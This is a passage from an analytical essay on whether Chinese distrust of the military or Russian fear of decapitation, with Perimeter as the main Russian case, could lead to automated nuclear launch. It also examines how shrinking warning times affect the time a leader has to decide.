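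The record is an imperfect guide to the future. For most of those decades China had a small, land-based arsenal, and its leaders could put control ahead of survivability because they fought no war that tested the choice. Submarines make the choice harder. If a missile unit on land loses contact with its superiors, an officer can deliver the orders in person, but nobody can do that for a submerged submarine. Cunningham notes that this may lead Chinese leaders to consider giving crews advance authority to launch, which would be a break with the past.

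### The loyal machine

The opposite argument starts from the same account of the Party's distrust. Horowitz and his co-authors suggested in 2019 that fear of a coup might lead a government to automate. On this view, the same fear might lead China to do so.

One argument that the Party might share control with a machine is that centralized command gives an enemy a reason to strike the leadership in Beijing. Delegating launch authority to officers would make such a decapitation strike less useful, but Xi may not trust any officer with that power. A machine has no patrons or protégés, doesn't take bribes and won't side with a rival faction. The leadership could also keep it switched off until a crisis, so Xi would give up no control in peacetime.

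A simple if/then system also appeals to a suspicious leader because engineers can test it in a way that nobody can test a general's loyalty.

One problem with the argument is that anyone who held the machine's codes could use it, including plotters who had seized the command centre and whose orders officers in the field might refuse. A leader who fears a coup would have to weigh the mutinies a machine could prevent against the help it would give plotters who had taken the capital.

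People would also have to design, install and repair the machine, and Xi may trust them no more than he trusts his commanders. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose he could give advance authority to ten officers and believes each has a 0.05% chance per year of misusing it. If the ten act independently, the chance that at least one misuses it is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰, or about 0.5%. If he puts the chance of a wrongful launch by a machine at 1%, he would prefer the officers.

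Then he uncovers widespread corruption and raises his estimate for each officer to 0.5%. The combined risk rises to about 4.9%, and the machine looks better. But if its builders belong to the same corrupt system, he may raise his estimate for the machine as well, say to 6%, which makes the officers the better option again. Both options are now several times riskier than at the start. His distrust has mostly strengthened the case for keeping all launch authority in Beijing, even though that leaves the arsenal exposed to a decapitation strike.

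Xi would have other ways to reduce that exposure. The missile force already has plans for reserve and rear command posts, which it staffs at the higher alert levels. Xi could also disperse civilian leaders and give one of them authority to act if he died. Something similar happened in October 1969, when Marshal Lin Biao sent Chinese leaders to different parts of the country during the border conflict with the Soviet Union. He also put the new nuclear missile units on alert, the only known time this has happened. But an heir with real launch authority could become a rival, which gives an autocrat some reason to prefer a machine even to a civilian.

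### What the purges since 2023 tell us

The purges are the best available test of how Xi responds to distrust. China Leadership Monitor dates the current wave to July 2023. Five of the six generals who served with Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022 have since been purged. Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister in 2023. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman, and Miao Hua, who had run the commission's political department. CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair* reported that He Weidong was the first serving vice chairman known to have been expelled from both the Party and the army.

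In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations into the senior vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the Joint Staff Department, Liu Zhenli. The Party expelled them in September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) listed official charges including forming cliques, taking bribes for promotions, and being disloyal and dishonest to the Party. The army's newspaper had earlier accused both men of undermining Xi's authority as chairman of the commission.

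Zhang Shengmin is the only general left on the commission. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reported that a Party meeting at the end of October promoted him to the Politburo. The meeting named nobody to fill the commission's empty seats, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). Zhang is a career political officer who led the army's anti-corruption work, and Outlook India's *China’s Politburo Explained* notes that he once served in the missile force.

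The Party has purged the Rocket Force more heavily than any other service. Lin and colleagues found that by February it had purged all four of the force's past commanders. They attribute this largely to an investigation of corrupt procurement going back to the force's creation, and partly to the closer scrutiny that comes with control of nuclear missiles. Across the PLA, they counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022. Another 65 were missing or possibly purged, but this figure is less certain because it is based on officers' absences from meetings they should have attended.

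Both arguments predict purges of this kind, so the purges alone are little help in deciding which is right. Corruption in procurement, however, weakens the case for a loyal machine, because an automatic launch system would presumably come from the same suppliers. Xi's response also seems to fit Singer's account better than Chang's. He has put an investigator beside him on the commission, installed acting commanders in many of the vacant posts and had the Party adopt another resolution on discipline. These are the Party's usual remedies for disloyalty, and they all rely on people. This evidence points towards the lower-risk assessment, but it is fairly weak because a secret launch system might not show up in any of it.

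The purges also make an automatic system look more necessary. A commission of two is easier to kill than one of seven, and it leaves fewer people with the standing to take over. Lin and colleagues report that two leaders of the Joint Operations Command Center, which probably relays launch orders, are among those purged or possibly purged. They found that the PLA can still relay and carry out orders, but they doubt that all the interim leaders could handle an unexpected crisis.

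Zhao's work on the politics of the build-up complicates both arguments, because each assumes that someone in Beijing is carefully comparing the risks. *Political drivers of China's nuclear buildup* (Zhao 2024) attributes the expansion partly to changes in how the leadership makes decisions, not only to outside threats. Replying to the strategist Ashley Tellis in APLN's *What Are China's Nuclear Weapons For?*, Zhao describes a centralised and compartmentalised system in which political loyalty often matters more than technical reasoning, and compares the results with the blunders of "zero COVID".

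If Zhao is right, Singer can't count on the system to reject a bad idea that Xi likes, since few people would dare to object. The higher-risk analyst also can't assume that a leadership that plans this badly will ever think through its exposure to decapitation.

### What coup-proofing research adds

Scholars use the term coup-proofing for the measures rulers take to stop their armies from overthrowing them. James Quinlivan's 1999 study of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia describes rulers who filled key posts from trusted families and communities, built parallel forces to balance the regular army, and had several security agencies watch everyone, including one another. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge found that regimes afraid of coups tended to promote officers for loyalty, restrict their training, centralise command and limit information sharing, and that their armies fought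 worse as a result.

China's habit of putting control ahead of survivability looks like the nuclear version of the same trade-off, which so far supports Singer. But Talmadge also found that the trade-off can change. Late in the war with Iran, when defeat had become the more pressing danger, Saddam Hussein gave some of his units better training and their commanders more freedom, and they fought much better. China's decades of strict control may therefore be a poor guide to what its leaders would do if they expected to lose their arsenal.

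These studies cover delegation to people, and none describes a ruler giving a machine a power he had refused his officers. The loyal-machine argument is therefore a plausible extension of the research, not one of its findings. China also fits the argument less well because the published charges against the generals concern cliques, bribes and disloyalty, not a planned coup. Saunders's *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* analyses the fall of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in terms of how much autonomy Xi allows the army. A ruler annoyed by his generals' independence has less reason to take risks with nuclear weapons than one who expects a coup.

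### Launch authority and the chairman's information

The Party's insistence on control strongly affects who may order a launch, but it affects the use of software that informs the chairman much less, because such software takes no formal authority from him.

Automation might even give Xi more control. A leader who suspects his officers of lying would probably like to see the data directly, and Xi has grounds for suspicion beyond the charges against his two top generals. In a speech published in October, he complained that officials were failing to carry out some directives or carrying them out wrongly, ABC Color reported. Cunningham cites Chinese media reports that some missile units postponed exercises until they had their best people or perfect weather, to score well. Live video and automatic data feeds give the leadership a way to monitor units without relying on their officers' reports.

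Analysts expect China to use AI for early warning and decision support. In 2019 Elsa Kania listed both among the uses that the PLA was starting to explore or might adopt. Saalman expects AI to help the Rocket Force sift large amounts of data and pass on its analysis quickly. None of these uses requires the Party to share the launch decision with a machine.

The purges make such software more dangerous. *Xi Jinping's military purges leave him increasingly powerful but isolated*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes the Central Military Commission as an extension of Xi's will and warns that he may end up surrounded by sycophants. The commission no longer has a general who made his career in operations.

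Suppose a new warning system reports, with high confidence, that missiles are heading for the silo fields. A commission of experienced commanders might include someone who had seen sensors produce false tracks and was willing to say so. Today the chairman would turn to a specialist in discipline. A duty officer could still object, but he has watched a generation of his superiors disappear, and he would know that if he wrongly called the alarm false, he would have failed to defend the country.

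The engineers who decide how much evidence the system needs before it raises an alarm could face similar pressure. If they require too little, it will give more false alarms, but if they require too much, it may miss an attack. Under the conditions Zhao describes, they might choose whichever error was less dangerous for their careers.

Storing warheads apart from missiles also leaves time to discover a false alarm before anyone can act on it. Analysts who fear decision support therefore worry more about the decline of this practice than those who fear automated launch do.

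### Observations that should change minds

Outsiders will probably get little help from Beijing and have to look for signs in satellite images, exercises, PLA texts and appointments. Zhao (2024) reports in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials want a more stable political relationship with Washington before they take on nuclear issues.

- Routine mating, meaning that China keeps warheads on most of its silo missiles in peacetime, would weaken the claim that the Party always puts control first. It should raise an analyst's estimate of automated launch only a little, since the United States keeps warheads on its missiles and leaves the launch decision to the president.
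- Advance launch authority for submarine crews would count against Singer's view that authoritarian leaders won't hand over such decisions to anyone. But it would count against the loyal machine too, because the Party would have faced the hardest version of the problem and chosen officers.
- Changed alert procedures could be more telling than either. At present the leadership has to order the alert that releases the warheads. If an exercise or a textbook showed sensors triggering that step automatically, before the leaders had met, a machine would be doing something that the Party has reserved for itself since the 1960s. A lower-risk analyst should then revise the estimate sharply.
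- A Chinese rule that named nuclear launch and required a human to authorise it would be modest evidence for the lower-risk assessment. Official language has recently moved the other way. Saalman points out that the November 2025 white paper speaks of human control over "relevant weapon systems", which is vaguer than what Xi affirmed with Biden in 2024.
- If Xi rebuilt the CMC with experienced commanders and settled who would take over after his death, a higher-risk analyst would have less reason to think he needs a machine. The Party congress due in the second half of 2027 will renew the leadership and is the next scheduled occasion for it. Xi is 73 and has no visible successor.

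## Does Russian fear of decapitation make automatic retaliation more likely?

The debate about China is mostly about whom its leader trusts. In Russia, the older worry is that nobody with authority would survive to order retaliation. Soviet leaders feared this enough to build Perimeter, which can send launch orders after the country's leaders are dead, and Russia has kept it. Some Western analysts think a government that built such a system will probably automate more of the process. Others give more weight to the fact that Soviet leaders seem to have kept people in the last step even when they were badly frightened.

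### Where the fear came from

Much of the evidence comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with Soviet officers and officials around the end of the Cold War. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a conversation with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces. He said that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first, and he mentioned new American missiles, multiple warheads and flying command posts. He also agreed that Presidential Directive 59 had influenced the Soviet General Staff. According to press accounts, this 1980 White House directive envisaged early attacks on Soviet leaders and their command system.

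American Pershing II missiles, which began arriving in West Germany in late 1983, seemed to threaten Soviet leaders personally. Vitalii Kataev, a former official in the Communist Party's defence department, told the same interviewers that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so they could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow. The range the United States gave for the missile fell short of Moscow, but Kataev evidently did not believe it. His department treated the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. American submarines added to the threat because they could fire from much closer to Moscow than the silos in the American Midwest.

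The KGB was also watching for an attack. In a 1981 speech, its chairman, Yuri Andropov, said its main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018).

Not everyone was equally afraid. Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser in the General Staff, said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that he and his colleagues had not really believed the Americans would attack, although there had been some frightening moments. But a government can prepare for something it thinks unlikely, and losing its whole leadership in a few minutes is an obvious thing to prepare for.

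### What keeps the fear alive

A 1987 treaty eliminated the Pershing missiles, but Russian planners have since found new reasons to worry. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) says the Russian military thinks long-range, precise conventional weapons could weaken its nuclear forces and its ability to retaliate. Russian experts also discuss a massive cyberattack on command and warning systems as a possible prelude to a nuclear strike. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) describes a newer concern in the Russian literature that AI-guided drones could hunt for nuclear forces or command posts.

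Russia's old fear of missiles based in Europe has also returned. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced plans to station long-range American missiles in Germany from 2026. Vladimir Putin replied that the missiles would be able to reach Russian centres of state and military command in about ten minutes.

Missile defence matters mainly because Russia might have few warheads left to retaliate with after a first strike. To use invented numbers, a defence that could stop 40 warheads would barely affect an attack with 1,000, but if a first strike had left Russia only 50, just ten would get through. Russia and China jointly condemned the American "Golden Dome" missile-defence plan in May 2025 as deeply destabilising.

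Russia's current nuclear doctrine, which Putin approved in November 2024, covers attacks on command systems. It allows a nuclear response if an adversary acts against critical state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation. The action need not be nuclear, so the clause could cover a cyberattack or a conventional missile strike. The 2020 version had a similar clause.

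Both versions also allow Russia to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the Russian nuclear specialist Pavel Podvig (2025) quotes a 2024 addition that extends this to a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". He reads the wording as a clear sign that launch on warning is possible. He also thinks Moscow may have published the wording to make attackers less certain, and that launch on warning need not be the option Russia prefers.

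Russia's nuclear doctrine officially acknowledges the fear of decapitation, but it leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president and doesn't mention automatic launch. It addresses the fear by threatening to respond sooner, which requires a living president. A public document would probably leave out any secret arrangement for retaliating after the president's death, so the omission of automatic launch is only weak evidence against it.

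### How Perimeter works

On 13 November 1984, a missile carrying a transmitter took off from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, in a test that showed it could order another missile to launch. About forty minutes later, a heavy intercontinental missile rose from a silo in Kazakhstan, according to Smith (2009) in *The Dead Hand*. The system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985 according to The Independent's review of David E Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, or in 1986 according to the Russian defence ministry's website, which Ryabikhin cites.

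The sequence is broadly the one that Schwartz and Horowitz outline, and other accounts fill in the details, not always in the same way:

1. Activation. In peacetime, Podvig writes, the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reports an attack, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff confer over a secure network. They can then use their "nuclear briefcases" to send a preliminary command. Ryabikhin says it takes codes from at least two of the three briefcases. This command launches nothing. It opens the channels for a launch order and authorises a reserve command post to give one if certain conditions hold.
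2. Sensors. Instruments look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet, now Russian, territory, such as a flash of light, a seismic shock, radiation or a jump in air pressure.
3. Lost contact. The system checks whether the links to the General Staff still work. In the magazine article that IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes, it shuts itself down if they do and if perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack.
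4. The duty crew. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the crew in the bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. Command rockets. The crew fires special missiles from silos that Korobushin said could withstand about 3,400 pounds of pressure per square inch. In flight they broadcast the launch order to the silo-based and submarine-based missiles that have survived.

The United States also had command rockets, in its Emergency Rocket Communications System, and Danilevich said the Soviet Union later built the same type of system. In the American version, someone had to push a button to launch the rocket. Most of the argument about Perimeter is therefore about the fourth step, and whether anyone in that bunker has a real choice.

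### Does the crew have to decide?

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, gave the most alarming account. In a 2003 article he wrote that radio nodes near Moscow could launch the communications rockets by remote control, and that the rockets could then launch virtually the entire Russian missile force "without human intervention". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) lists him among those who held that Perimeter entered service with an automatic trigger.

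In the comments on Podvig's blog post *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a reader asked him about Blair's passage. Podvig answered that missiles could indeed leave their silos without any action by the local crews, but that this has little to do with who decides to send the order, and that Blair had confused the two. Perimeter, he wrote, "did not and does not have" an automatic response. He may well be right about the quoted passage, because somebody could still be operating the remote controls.

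The American journalist David Hoffman calls the system semi-automatic in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of his book on the period. He describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground, and he thinks the fate of the Earth would depend on them. In a talk that Daily Kos (2009) transcribed, he said the crew had a checklist of three conditions and called the officers a "human firewall".

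Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces, helped build Perimeter. He was a main source for Thompson (2009), the *Wired* article that made the system widely known. In that article too, the decision to press the button is made by a person in the bunker, who might be a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. Many later descriptions of Perimeter repeat this article, so they add less confirmation than their number suggests.

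Podvig, who has used Yarynich's book on nuclear command, is the most cautious of the four. He describes Perimeter as one of several communication links and says no outsider knows how much autonomy the crew at the reserve post would have. But he concludes that someone in the chain of command would have to assess the situation before a launch.

Part of the difficulty is that "decide" is ambiguous. The crew may have orders to launch once every item on the checklist is true, in which case the leaders made the decision when they sent the preliminary command and the officers only carry it out, although they could disobey. Or the crew may be allowed to launch but not required to. Hoffman's and Thompson's descriptions suggest that the officers have real discretion, but neither establishes what the written orders require. RAND's description of Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch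 "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership" would be accurate in either case.

The distinction would matter most after an accident. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for a mistake. But suppose one missile, fired by accident during a crisis, hits Moscow after the leaders have sent the preliminary command. It kills the leaders who could have judged it an accident, the sensors register a nuclear explosion, and the links to the leadership fail. A computer following the checklist would launch, but the crew, seeing the same readings, could notice that the other cities were still there and wait.

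### The fully automatic version

Soviet engineers did design a version without the crew, and their former colleagues disagree about what became of it.

Korobushin told his interviewers in December 1992 that the system was in place. He said it would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed. He added that it was switched off and that Moscow would activate it only in a crisis.

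Nine months later the missile engineer Viktor Surikov gave a different account, recorded by Hines and colleagues. He said he and his team had designed the trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would fire the command rockets if the leaders were dead or cut off. The director of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, turned it down. Surikov said Akhromeyev did so on the advice of Korobushin, who had told the Americans that the trigger existed.

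Danilevich said that the leadership had considered an automatic system and rejected it because it could start a nuclear war by accident. But in the same interview he described command missiles that would launch after seismic readings showed a massive hit, and he did not make clear who or what would fire them.

Korobushin's claim has several other possible explanations. The sensors may have existed but sent their data to a crew, which he may have left out in a conversation that lasted about an hour and survives only in notes. He may have wanted former enemies to think Russian retaliation was certain. Or the trigger may have gone into service in some form that Surikov did not know about.

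A 1985 internal memo supports Surikov's account. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Podvig, who published the passage, notes that Belyakov wanted the leadership to activate the system in a crisis and to notify the adversary. Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for a system the country already had. The memo also fits Surikov's story that the defence industry wanted an automatic trigger and the General Staff opposed it. It doesn't rule out a later change of mind, but Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the command system has never worked in a fully automated mode.

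According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Hoffman's book, one motive for the automatic version was that Soviet commanders worried human operators might suffer pangs of conscience. Burr and Savranskaya retell a general's story that gives this worry some support. During a 1972 exercise, the general said, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a button and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

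### Would the state that built Perimeter automate further?

The first reason to expect more automation is that little is left to automate. According to Hoffman, machines already detect the explosions, test the communication links and carry the launch order, while a few officers must act on the readings before the rockets launch. The fear of decapitation that led the Soviet Union to build the system persists in Russia, and at least some of the people who built missiles wanted to automate the officers' role too.

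Russia has also removed people from other steps. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of the missile-warning satellites planned a visual channel so that an operator could help judge an alarm, but later dropped it. They argued that highly qualified professionals had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator was less well trained and subject to emotion. The same argument would apply to an officer in a bunker. Ryabikhin also describes a newer command system that can send orders straight to the launchers. He repeats a claim that Perimeter's central software relies on AI, but it deserves little weight because he calls it unconfirmed.

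The Soviet military, however, rejected the automatic trigger in or soon after the most frightening years of the late Cold War. If Surikov and Danilevich are right, the officers who feared an American first strike also feared starting a war by accident. Better software would not remove the fear of accidental war, because leaders would still have to trust a machine that nobody could test in a real nuclear attack.

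Perimeter may even have made a hasty launch less likely. Thompson told KPBS (2009) that Soviet leaders thought they might have only ten minutes to respond to an alarm that could turn out to be a flock of geese. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another veteran Thompson interviewed, who said the system's purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads".

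A small calculation shows how this could work. Let q be the probability, in a leader's mind, that an alarm is real. Let s be the chance that waiting would cost him the ability to retaliate. F is the harm of launching on a false alarm, and N is the harm of failing to retaliate after a real attack. He should launch at once only if

q × s × N > (1 − q) × F.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Russian leader thinks a mistaken launch is ten times worse than a failure to retaliate. Without a backup, he sees an 80% chance that waiting would leave Russia unable to retaliate against a real attack, so he should launch only if he is more than 92.6% sure the attack is real. With the Perimeter backup switched on, that chance falls to 10%, and he needs to be more than 99% sure. If he were 95% sure, he would launch without Perimeter but wait with it. This benefit depends on his trusting Perimeter,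 and the calculation leaves out the chance that Perimeter itself makes a mistake.

Even if Perimeter allowed Soviet leaders to wait before retaliating, the interviews suggest that some people close to the system did not expect them to. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before it launched. But Korobushin said the main aim had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. Some missiles were ready in 60 seconds, and an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. Surikov went further and told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their forces could ride out an attack.

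Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on the Russian military, makes points that support both sides. In an April 2024 paper for CNAS, which Fox News quotes, he writes that Perimeter's continued existence implies "the preference for semiautomatic, instead of fully automated, systems". He also thinks Perimeter reduces the risk of miscalculation by sparing leaders a rushed decision. Yet he expects Russia's nuclear forces to use AI to analyse data and support decisions, and he says Russian technologists imagine a slow evolution towards as little human involvement as possible. These views are compatible if AI is used for warning and analysis while a human still takes the last step. But Russia may have kept a system from the 1980s because it works and would be expensive to replace, in which case its survival reveals little about what Russia's leaders would order today.

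The argument from fear has a gap that neither side discusses much. Fear of decapitation is a good reason to want a backup that works after the leaders are dead, but Russia already has one. Removing the crew would protect Russia only against the possibility that the crew would fail to act. Suppose the leadership thinks there is a 90% chance that the officers would launch. A perfect machine would raise that to 100%, but an attacker who was not deterred by a 90% chance of nuclear retaliation is unlikely to be deterred by the increase. The leadership would also lose its only protection against the accident in Moscow described above.

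The case for fully automatic launch is stronger if the leadership thinks its officers would probably refuse to launch, or if its aim is coercion, as in Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonian example. Distrust of officers and coercion are therefore better reasons than fear of decapitation to expect fully automatic launch in Russia.

Leaders who fear decapitation can also protect their ability to retaliate without automating it. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had come to rely on a reserve of mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy practically could not destroy, with several command centres able to send the launch order. According to one Soviet document that Podvig cites, planners expected only about 15% of the mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought that even those would be enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

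The history slightly favours the lower-risk assessment of fully automatic launch, but this conclusion depends heavily on one refusal by a few officers in the 1980s. Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet general secretary could not order a launch alone, and the General Staff was evidently strong enough to block a project that the party's industrial officials supported. It is much less clear whether today's General Staff would refuse Putin or a successor.

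### What Russian officials have said since

Russian officials have mentioned Perimeter in public several times, usually to remind somebody that it exists.

The most authoritative statement came from Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He described its rockets as a way to get the order to launchers that the ordinary signal could not reach. That fits Podvig's description of a communication system, but a commander could say the same about a system with an automatic trigger he preferred not to mention.

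Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same force, said in 2018 that Perimeter was working and that Russia had improved it. He did not say how, and an improvement could as easily mean better radios or new rockets as a smaller role for the crew. He also warned that Russia would have few missiles left to launch by the time the system operated. If the United States put medium-range missiles in Europe again, he thought Russia might have to consider striking first. Yesin, who knew Perimeter well and feared decapitation, was therefore talking about pre-emption, which would be at least as dangerous as more automation and requires no automated system.

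Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, brought up the Dead Hand in July 2025 during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. He told Trump to remember how dangerous it could be, and in the same sentence called it nonexistent. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark is evidence that Russian politicians find the Dead Hand useful as a threat, but not evidence of whether the system is automatic, since he would have had the same reason to mention it either way.

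Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret. Hoffman thinks this was a dangerous mistake, because an adversary who doesn't know about a guaranteed retaliation can't be deterred by it. Thompson says they kept it secret because they wanted to stop the Americans from disabling it and had built it mainly to restrain themselves. Belyakov's plan to notify the adversary was for a version of the system that Soviet leaders never adopted.

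### Poseidon is a different kind of machine

Some writers treat Poseidon as a second sign that Russia is automating nuclear war. It is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead and steers itself across the ocean. Putin unveiled it in March 2018 with several other weapons that he presented as an answer to American missile defence. In October 2025 he said Russia had tested one with its reactor running.

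Poseidon's autonomy begins after somebody has ordered it to attack. An intercontinental missile also guides itself to its target after leaving the silo, and nobody calls that automated launch. Poseidon needs more autonomy than a missile because it has to navigate a long voyage under water and perhaps avoid obstacles and pursuers. It could get lost or hit the wrong place, and those are serious dangers, but a person would still have made the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

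If Russia sent Poseidon torpedoes to sea before a war with orders to attack on losing contact with Moscow, a missing radio signal would start the attack, with no crew aboard to question it. That would be automated launch, in a form more dangerous than any confirmed version of Perimeter. There is no public evidence that Russia plans this. Analysts who worry about Poseidon should focus less on how well it steers and more on what it would do if it lost contact after leaving port.

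Poseidon does support the weaker claim that Moscow will accept a good deal of autonomy in a nuclear weapon to ensure retaliation. It also gives Russia a way to get past missile defences without letting a machine decide whether to launch.

### The facts that would decide between the readings

The most useful evidence would be the text of the crew's orders. If the officers must launch once the checklist is complete, Perimeter is closer to automated launch than Hoffman's phrase "human firewall" suggests, and replacing them with a computer would be a smaller step. Podvig's and Bendett's view is much stronger if the officers have real discretion to refuse.

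The records of Akhromeyev's decision would show whether the Soviet Union ever installed the automatic trigger. If Korobushin was right that it was installed but switched off, a Russian leader might only have to order it switched back on. If Surikov was right that it was never installed, Russia would have to build and test it, and someone would have to overturn the old objection.

For now, the best evidence would be how Yesin's "improvement" changed the bunker. If the modernised Perimeter still had a reserve post where officers worked shifts and practised refusing false alarms in exercises, that would be strong evidence against further automation. Closure of the post while the command rockets stayed on duty would be even stronger evidence for it, unless the crew had simply moved.

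An official Russian promise of human control, like the one Biden and Xi made, would be welcome, but it would not show which of these possibilities is true, because Russia could keep it with a crew that must obey a checklist. An announcement that Russia had switched on an automatic system in a crisis would also be ambiguous. Belyakov proposed this kind of announcement in 1985, but a government that had no such system and wanted the benefit of one would say the same thing.

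## Do shorter warning times push states towards automation?

Putin complained that American missiles in Germany could reach Russian command centres in about ten minutes, partly because that would leave little time to think. Many Western writers argue from figures like this that as warning times shorten, people will be too slow to decide and governments will have to hand more of the decision to machines. Shorter flight times do leave a leader much less time, but it is less clear that a leader has to act before the missiles arrive.

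### How much time a leader has

A leader who wants to retaliate before the enemy's warheads land can use only the part of the missile's flight that the other steps leave over:

time to decide = flight time − (detection + assessment + consultation + transmission + launch preparation).

Suppose the steps in brackets take 8 minutes in total. A 30-minute flight then leaves the leader 22 minutes to decide, a 10-minute flight leaves 2, and an 8-minute flight leaves none. Cutting the flight from 30 minutes to 10 reduces flight time by two thirds but time to decide by about nine tenths, because the other steps take as long as before.

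Published figures exist for some of these steps. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Korobushin's Soviet figures, the best for the end of the chain, are 13 seconds for transmission and 60 for launch. If the Chinese alert time is counted from the incoming missile's launch, these steps take at most 5.2 minutes in total. This total is only a rough guide because it combines figures from two countries and two eras.

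| Flight time | Time to decide, if all other steps take 8 minutes (illustrative) | Time for assessment, consultation and decision together (published figures) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (Russia to the United States) | 22 minutes | 24.8 minutes |
| 15 minutes (submarine near the coast) | 7 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| 10 minutes (Putin's figure for missiles in Germany) | 2 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

These figures seem high compared with the American estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes. If that estimate assumes a 30-minute flight, the other steps must take more than 20 minutes. Waiting for a second sensor to confirm the alert probably takes up much of that time, because a ground radar can't see a missile until it is well into its flight. A long-range warhead covers roughly 400 kilometres a minute, so a radar that first detects it 4,000 kilometres from its target gives about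 ten minutes' notice, 20 minutes into a 30-minute flight.

The same delay may explain a pessimistic estimate of how long Chinese leaders would have to decide. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, expects launch on warning to leave them only "a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact" (quoted in Cheng 2025, *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*).

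A government that acted on its satellites alone could gain about 16 minutes, but it would be relying on one kind of evidence. A government short of time might well stop waiting for a second kind long before it considered letting a computer launch its missiles.

### What new weapons do to the sum

A ballistic missile based closer to its target arrives minutes sooner. Putin's ten minutes is the clearest example, and losing that time would be serious for a Russian leader who feels he must launch before impact. But a missile's speed can be a poor guide to how much warning it gives. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies no faster than an airliner and would need well over an hour to cover 1,500 kilometres. Yet it gives off little heat, as Richter and Tom (2026) point out in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, so satellites may miss it. Its target could therefore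 have less warning than it would of a ballistic missile that arrives in ten minutes.

A missile fired from a submarine in the western Pacific could reach Beijing several minutes before another reached two of China's three new silo fields, because Beijing is close to the coast and those fields, near Yumen and Hami, are far inland. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security lists geography among the difficulties China would face in launching promptly. An attacker might exploit the gap by killing China's leaders first. That is a reason to move them or name a successor, but neither step would make the missiles launch any faster.

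The effect of hypersonic weapons on warning time is harder to judge because their name emphasises speed, but ordinary intercontinental missiles already fly at hypersonic speed. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, then glides at a lower altitude and can change course. Satellites can still detect the rocket, so the first alert need not come later. But radar detects the glider later, because the curve of the Earth hides it for longer. To use rough, invented numbers, a glider that covers 300 kilometres a minute and stays hidden until it is 1,000 kilometres away would leave just over three minutes between radar confirmation and impact. Transmission and launch would take more than one of those minutes. The glider's changes of course also make its target harder to work out, so assessment takes longer.

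Nazir and Imtiaz's Irregular Warfare Center commentary, *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, says that hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons have left less time for human verification than at any point since the Cold War, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible for anti-satellite weapons, because a country that loses its satellites may have to wait for its radars to detect incoming missiles. If American weapons disabled China's satellites, China would lose the early alert it would otherwise get three or four minutes after a launch.

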